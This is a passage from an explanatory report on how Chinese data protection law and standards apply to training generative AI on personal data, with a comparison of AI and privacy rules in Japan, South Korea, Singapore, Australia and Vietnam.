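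In Chinese scholarship, Wang Wanqing (2026) takes a middle position in *Legal use of publicly available personal data in machine learning*. Wang favours open use of public personal data for training but accepts that its use in generative AI can infringe people's rights, and proposes different safeguards at each stage. Developers would assess a crawl's legitimacy and potential impact before collecting data, apply protections suited to the type of data when they put the model to use, and disclose information about training data after release so that people can intervene.

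This approach fits the PIPL better than a rule under which one defamatory answer would make the whole training set unlawful. Harmful output is evidence of a risk that the developer should have assessed, and the size of that risk depends on the data and the safeguards. Relying on the public-data basis therefore seems safer for an official's published speeches than for old forum posts about a private person. Neither 2025 standard defines "significant impact", so companies that rely on this basis still take a legal risk.

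### Users' prompts

A company can more easily get consent for prompts because it already has a relationship with its users. Article 14 requires consent to be informed, voluntary and explicit, and Article 15 lets people withdraw it. Under Article 16, a company may not refuse service to someone who withholds consent unless it needs the data to provide the service. A chatbot can usually answer a question without using it for later training, so a provider would find it hard to make consent to training a condition of access.

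TC260's 2024 document allowed providers to train on prompts only if users had authorised it. It also required a simple way to opt out within four clicks of the main screen. The 2025 general standard keeps the opt-out, but it gives four clicks only as an example of a convenient method and also permits voice commands. Providers must tell users prominently that they collect prompts for training and how to turn this off.

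Providers that offer an opt-out still need users' consent, and both 2025 standards also require records showing that users authorised the use of their prompts. Caixin Global doubts that users fully understand the terms on retention and training, and calls for clearer consent, especially for minors and sensitive data. The PIPL treats all personal data of children under 14 as sensitive and requires a parent or guardian to consent to its use. China had 602 million generative AI users in December 2025, of whom 26.4% were 19 or younger.

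Prompts can also contain data about other people. A user who asks a chatbot for advice about a colleague's illness cannot consent on the colleague's behalf, so the user's authorisation would not give the company a legal basis to train on that information.

In April 2026, the CAC and four other departments announced final measures on human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots. The measures also bar providers from giving users' interaction data to third parties, according to GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026).

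### Old customer records

A company may already hold customer service conversations that it collected to resolve complaints. Paulger thinks it may be able to rely on the customers' original consent if the stated purposes included training generative models. Otherwise it would probably need fresh consent, which Article 14 requires whenever the purpose changes. The company should have the customers' contact details, so asking them is at least feasible.

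The company should first check whether it may still hold the records. Article 19 limits storage to the shortest period necessary for the original purpose, and Article 47 requires deletion once that purpose is achieved. Giving the records to an AI developer for the developer's own purposes also requires separate consent under Article 23.

Anonymisation would avoid the need for fresh consent, because anonymised data falls outside the PIPL. To count as anonymised, data must be processed so that nobody can identify the person or restore the original information. Replacing names with codes is normally only de-identification. De-identified records remain personal data because someone with additional information can still work out who the person is.

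The training data standard is stricter for fine-tuning, in which a developer adapts a general model to a particular field, than for initial training. Using any personal data that remains after filtering requires the person's authorisation, and this clause mentions no alternative.

### Profiling users from their inputs

The draft Generative AI Measures banned providers from profiling users based on their inputs and usage patterns. Article 11 of the final text omits this ban. Sun and Zeng conclude that providers now appear to have "greater leeway" to build profiles.

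Josh Lee Kok Thong and FPF Asia-Pacific are right that the outright ban on profiling has gone, but the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) still limits it. A provider needs a legal basis for profiling, must tell users the purpose and may collect only the data necessary for it. If it uses a profile to target advertising, it must give users a way to refuse, and it may not use the profile to set unreasonable prices. It needs separate consent if the profile includes sensitive data, such as a medical condition mentioned in a prompt. A provider must complete an impact assessment before it profiles users to make automated decisions.

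### Data inside a trained model

Article 6 of the PIPL, which limits collection to the minimum necessary for the purpose, is one of three principles in the law that are particularly difficult to apply to large models. Paulger notes that web crawls may contain a great deal of personal data that training does not need and that developers cannot easily remove. The training data standard recommends de-identification, but it also requires developers to label each sample with its source, including a user identifier when the sample came from a user. The identifier makes a person's data easier to find but preserves a link to the person. Developers should store that link separately under tighter access controls.

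Article 8 of the personal information law requires companies to ensure the quality of personal data and avoid harm from inaccurate or incomplete data. Article 46 lets people ask for corrections, but correcting a stored record does not change a model already trained on the earlier version. A model trained on accurate data can also still give inaccurate answers.

Deletion raises the same difficulty. Under Article 47, people can ask a company to delete their data if they withdraw consent or if the company used the data unlawfully, among other grounds. Withdrawing consent does not make earlier training unlawful, but the company must delete the data it still holds. Where deletion is "technically hard to realize", the company must stop doing anything with the data except storing it and taking necessary security measures.

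It is unclear how this exception applies to a trained model. If a court decided that the model contained personal data, continuing to run it would go beyond storage. The company might then have to retrain the model, withdraw it or persuade the court that filtering answers about the person was enough. If only the original dataset counted as personal data, deleting the person's entries would be enough.

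The 2025 standards do not settle how deletion requests apply to trained models. The training data standard requires developers to delete a person's information within a set time after a request, but the methods it recommends, such as overwriting or physically destroying storage media, would not remove information from a trained model. The general standard mentions machine unlearning, a group of techniques for removing the influence of particular data from a model, but only as a way to deal with hidden backdoors.

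### Fines and enforcement

The PIPL has two levels of penalty. For an ordinary violation, regulators can order corrections, confiscate unlawful income and suspend or terminate the app's service. A company that refuses to correct the problem can also be fined up to 1 million yuan. In serious cases, Article 66 allows a fine of up to 50 million yuan, which is 500 times the maximum in the Recommendation Provisions, or up to 5% of annual revenue. Managers and others directly responsible can also be fined up to 1 million yuan and temporarily banned from senior positions.

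People can also claim compensation. Under Article 69, a company is liable if its use of personal data infringes someone's rights and causes harm, unless it proves that it was not at fault. Prosecutors and designated consumer groups can sue when a violation affects many people. Caixin Global mentions a public-interest lawsuit in Hangzhou over an AI-generated face that passed a liveness check, a test meant to confirm that a real person is in front of the camera.

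Regulators continue to enforce the PIPL against apps in general. Barbara Li, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, reported for IAPP that in June 2026 provincial internet, industry and police authorities removed or suspended many apps and mini-programs for violations and imposed heavy fines. She does not say how many of these cases involved AI.

The same month, TC260 proposed changes to GB/T 35273, the national standard on personal data security. The draft would require explicit consent for deep synthesis that uses biometric data, and would restrict user profiling, automated decisions and connections between apps and large language models. It would also require companies to keep records showing their legal basis. Comments closed on 16 August. In *China proposes significant amendments to the National Standard on Personal Information Protection*, Li and Zhou describe the amendments as nonbinding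 but expect them to influence enforcement.

The revised standard would also directly affect AI training. The 2025 training data standard requires personal data in training sets to meet the latest edition of GB/T 35273, so TC260's changes will apply once they are final, without an amendment to the training data standard.

In August, Caixin Global reported that the CAC had also proposed rules for companies that handle personal data on a large scale. The proposed rules cover encryption, de-identification, anonymisation and access controls, and encourage certification.

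## How do China's rules differ from those elsewhere in the Asia-Pacific?

In May 2024, China was the only one of the five countries in FPF's 2024 report with binding rules written for generative AI. South Korea and Vietnam have since brought binding AI laws into force, and Japan has passed an AI law that carries no penalties. Singapore and Australia still rely mainly on guidance. China's rules remain unusual because they require companies to control political content and register algorithms that can influence public opinion.

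### How FPF compared the countries

FPF APAC began the project in April 2023 and covered Australia, China, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. Paulger compared laws, guidelines and consultation papers, and drew on two roundtables with regulators, companies, academics and civil society groups. FPF held the first in Singapore in July 2023, with Singapore's data protection regulator, and the second online in October.

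At the first roundtable, Paulger described most of the region as favouring voluntary frameworks, with China as the exception. More than 80 people attended, according to Pang, Guañuna and colleagues in *FPF at Singapore PDP Week 2023*, and participants generally preferred applying existing principles step by step to passing binding rules. This is weak evidence of opinion across the region, because the seven opening speakers included staff from Microsoft, Google and Meta but nobody from a Chinese company or regulator. Paulger adds that his report does not represent the participants' views.

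The report covers only what private organisations must or should do under general rules. It leaves out public bodies, rules for particular sectors such as finance, and questions of intellectual property, competition, labour and the environment. It therefore misses a difference between China and Japan. China's Generative AI Measures forbid training that infringes intellectual property rights, while Japan, according to the International Bar Association's *Japan's emerging framework for responsible AI*, relies on guidance about how existing statutes apply, including the Copyright Act.

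### Legal force, roles and regulators

Paulger compares the countries by whether their policies bind companies, whether those policies separate the duties of developers from those of deployers (companies that use someone else's AI), and which agency leads. The table gives one example per country as of May 2024.

| Country | Example | Binding? | Division of roles | Leading body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
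| Australia | Online safety regulator's position statement on generative AI (August 2023) | No | One term, "service providers", for all stages | Industry department |
| China | Generative AI Measures (August 2023) | Yes | One term, "service providers", for all stages | CAC |
| Japan | Guidelines for AI Business Operators (April 2024) | No | Developers, providers and business users | Economy ministry |
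| Singapore | Proposed Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI (January 2024) | No | Partly separated | Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) |
| South Korea | Policy on safe use of personal information in AI (August 2023) | No, but it explains a binding data law | Advice for each stage of development and use | Science ministry for AI, data protection regulator for privacy |

Japan's guidelines give developers, providers and business users different duties. For example, a developer should document how it collected its training data, a provider should monitor the finished service for bias, and a business user should stay within the uses the provider intended. Singapore has proposed dividing responsibility by how much control each company has, as cloud providers already do with their customers.

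Paulger's description of China fits the Generative AI Measures but not the Deep Synthesis Provisions, which give technical supporters their own duties.

Josh Lee Kok Thong calls South Korea's approach a hybrid. In 2024 its science ministry was still working on a general AI law, while the data protection regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), issued guidance and enforced existing law.

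### What the countries agreed on

Policymakers in all five countries had identified the same five risks:

- factual errors
- lack of transparency
- inappropriate use of personal data
- malicious use
- biased or discriminatory output

All five countries also recommended that companies set up internal AI governance and publish information about their systems. Paulger lists identifying AI-made content among the measures that at least four countries recommended, but in his conclusions he calls that recommendation unanimous.

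The shared list leaves out the political content that Chinese rules prohibit, such as violations of core socialist values. Countries that agree false information is a risk may also disagree about who should decide what is false.

### The warning about fragmentation

Paulger mainly recommends that policymakers make their rules compatible. Within a country, several laws may apply to the same AI system and contradict each other. Differences between countries' rules raise the cost of compliance, though Paulger gives no figures, and could discourage investment and leave people with uneven data protection. The region has no body like the European Union to coordinate its laws.

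He suggests aligning national rules with international frameworks, especially the one the G7 produced in 2023 under Japan's presidency, and agreeing on what terms such as "foundation model" mean. He also suggests that regulators coordinate with each other and explain how existing laws apply to generative AI.

Lee made a similar case when FPF launched the report with the South Korean law firm Lee & Ko. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *New Report Examines Generative AI Governance Frameworks Across the Asia-Pacific Region* (2024), he said the region was at an "inflection point" in the governance and regulation of generative AI, a phrase the report also uses. He also spoke of a need to "harmonize" the region's fragmented regulation. That goes further than the report's recommendation of "alignment and interoperability", which would let countries keep different rules as long as companies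 could comply with all of them at once.

### Soft AI policy, hard data law

The contrast between China's binding rules and its neighbours' voluntary ones applies only to rules written for AI. Paulger points out that all five countries have binding data protection laws and regulators to enforce them. Companies must also obey laws on fraud, defamation and consumer protection, and Singapore has had a law against online falsehoods since 2019.

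Japan and South Korea both used data protection law against OpenAI in 2023. On 2 June, Japan's regulator told the company to avoid collecting sensitive data without a legal basis, such as consent, and to delete or anonymise any it collected before using it for training. The regulator also told OpenAI to let users keep their prompts out of training and to explain its purposes in Japanese. Paulger calls this an enforcement decision, but his appendix describes a notice containing recommendations and mentions no fine.

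South Korea's PIPC went further and fined OpenAI 3.6 million won, about $2,700. Paulger's appendix dates the outcome to 27 July 2023, though his overview gives March, when the investigation began. The PIPC found that OpenAI had failed to report a data breach affecting nearly 700 Korean users and had no privacy policy or consent procedure in Korean. It also objected that ChatGPT accepted users from the age of 13, although Korean law sets the age for independent consent at 14.

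A fine of that size would not deter a large company, but the PIPC has stronger powers. In February 2025 it announced a suspension of new downloads of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek over possible breaches of data protection law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*. South Korea's general AI law would not take effect for almost another year.

### One web crawl under four laws

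A company that crawls public web pages to train a chatbot might collect a manager's profile from a business website and a forum post describing a neighbour's illness. As Paulger summarises them, the four countries' laws lead to different results for the two pages.

**Singapore** is the most permissive of the five countries. Its law lets companies collect and use publicly available personal data without consent, and official guidelines require only that the data was public when the company collected it. Singapore is also the only one where Paulger finds no general consent requirement for sensitive data, so the exception appears to cover both pages. The company must still have a purpose that a reasonable person would consider appropriate.

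**Japan** does not normally require consent for the manager's profile, but the company must specify its purpose, stay within it and, with some exceptions, inform the people concerned. The forum post contains health data, which is sensitive, so the company needs consent unless the sick person, a government body or another listed source made the information public, and the list does not include neighbours.

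Paulger writes that companies would probably have little difficulty using public data in Japan because the law seems to require only that the data be public. But his table shows that, for sensitive data, it also matters who published it. In a notice to OpenAI, the regulator told the company to minimise the sensitive data in what it collected, which supports the stricter reading.

**South Korea** has no specific exception for public data. To use the profile, the company would have to show that its legitimate interest clearly outweighs the manager's rights and that its use is reasonable in scope. Safeguards against defamatory answers would strengthen its case. Using the forum post requires consent, which a crawler has no practical way to get.

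**Australia** has no exception for public data or legitimate interests. The company can collect the profile if it reasonably needs the data for its business, collects it lawfully and fairly, and could not practicably get it from the manager directly. It needs consent to collect the forum post, and Paulger finds no exception that would generally cover AI training.

For the manager's profile, China is not clearly the strictest of the five. The PIPL has a limited legal basis for using public data, while South Korea and Australia have none. All of these laws apply even if a country's AI guidelines are voluntary.

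In July 2025, Lee told a conference in Singapore that regulators in Japan and South Korea were considering more legal bases for processing personal data, to increase the supply of training data (Ang and Akash, *FPF at PDP Week 2025*). One South Korean bill would let companies reuse personal data for AI development if anonymised data would not work well, the risk to people was minimal and the PIPC confirmed that the safeguards were adequate.

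### South Korea's AI law

Until South Korea's AI Framework Act took effect on 22 January 2026, China was the only one of the five jurisdictions with binding rules for generative AI. FPF's analysis of the act credits Lee as a contributor, not as an author.

Companies must tell users in advance when a product uses generative AI and label its output. If synthetic sounds, images or video are hard to tell from reality, it must be clear to users that AI made them. For creative works, companies may display the notice in a way that does not spoil the work.

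South Korea's AI act sets stricter duties for "high-impact" AI in fields such as healthcare, energy, hiring and lending. Companies must manage risks, explain results as far as technically possible, protect users, keep records and ensure human oversight. They assess for themselves whether a system is high-impact, and can ask the science ministry to confirm. The act distinguishes developers from deployers but gives both largely the same duties. It also applies to foreign companies whose AI affects the Korean market or Korean users.

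South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, about $21,000. This is low, but higher than the 100,000 yuan maximum in China's Recommendation Provisions. China's much larger fines come from national laws such as the PIPL.

In the first year of its AI Basic Act, South Korea has put guidance and establishing the system ahead of punishment (심, 2026, *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*). Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026) reported that companies were still worried about the criteria for high-impact AI after six months. FPF expects a further difficulty because the act puts the science ministry in charge without addressing the PIPC's role, so a company that uses personal data may have to satisfy both regulators.

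The Korean government still uses voluntary policy alongside the act. In August 2026 it announced national AI ethics principles with three core values and seven guidelines. Experts said the principles lacked legal force and specific standards (Lee Gyu-lee, 2026, *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity*).

### Japan's AI law

Japan's parliament passed its AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and most of it took effect a week later. The act mainly directs the government to support research, share computing power and data, issue guidelines and write a national AI plan. A new headquarters chaired by the prime minister leads the work, and the government has since approved the first plan, according to White & Case's *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law*.

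Japan's AI Promotion Act gives businesses one direct duty, to cooperate with government measures. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* describes this as a non-binding duty to "endeavor to cooperate", but it relies on a machine translation. PPC Land's *Asia's AI laws are finally here and they couldn't be more different*, which cites the official translation, states that businesses "must cooperate".

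Japan has moved from guidelines to a statute, but its AI policy has little more legal force over companies because the act contains no penalties. The government can investigate cases in which AI infringes people's rights and advise companies. FPF adds, citing Japanese media, that the government could probably also name companies in serious cases.

### Vietnam, Singapore and Australia

The 2024 report did not cover Vietnam, which now has one of the region's most demanding AI laws, in force since 1 March 2026. The law sorts systems into three levels of risk. Before launching a high-risk system, a provider must show that the system meets the law's requirements. An approved body must assess the high-risk systems on a list set by the prime minister, but providers can assess the others themselves.

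Under Vietnam's law, if a high-risk AI system causes harm even though everyone followed the rules, the deployer must compensate the victim, with narrow exceptions. The deployer can then seek a contribution from the developer or provider if they have an agreement. By contrast, researchers disagree about whether China's Generative AI Measures make a careful provider liable for a bad result. Much of Vietnam's law is still new in practice. Existing systems have until March 2027 to comply, or until September 2027 if they are in healthcare, education or finance.

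Lee's co-authored work on Vietnam covers its data laws rather than its AI law. *Making Sense of Vietnam's Latest Data Protection and Governance Regime* (Shivhare, Lee and Paulger, 2025) covers the Law on Protection of Personal Data and the Law on Data.

Singapore has no general AI law. It instead gives companies testing tools and a programme for trying out ways to check AI systems. Ashurst's *Asia* describes Singapore's approach as voluntary. At the July 2025 conference, Lee Wan Sie of the IMDA said regulation would always be "playing catch-up" with AI.

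According to Kolluru's *AI Policy and Regulatory Frameworks in the Indo-Pacific*, Australia is also developing guidelines and oversight bodies rather than an AI law like those in Japan, South Korea and Vietnam. Its binding changes have come through privacy law. Amendments passed in 2024 require more transparency about automated decisions, strengthen the regulator's powers and let people sue over serious invasions of privacy.

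### One chatbot in late 2026

A company offering the same general-purpose chatbot across the region would now face very different duties. In China, a chatbot able to influence public opinion needs a security assessment, an algorithm filing and tests that include political questions. South Korea requires notices and labels but has no comparable political tests. Vietnam's checks before launch depend on the harm a system could do to people or the state, so an ordinary chatbot might avoid the strictest ones. Japan expects the company to cooperate, and Singapore has no AI-specific requirements.

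Paulger and Lee warned about this fragmentation, and it has grown since 2024 because more of the differing rules are now legally binding. *APAC Tech Policy Enters Complex Phase* (2026), by the software industry group BSA, also describes Asian and Australian rulemaking as moving at different speeds. However, the countries have moved closer together on labelling. Paulger found that it was a common recommendation, and both China and South Korea now require it by law.
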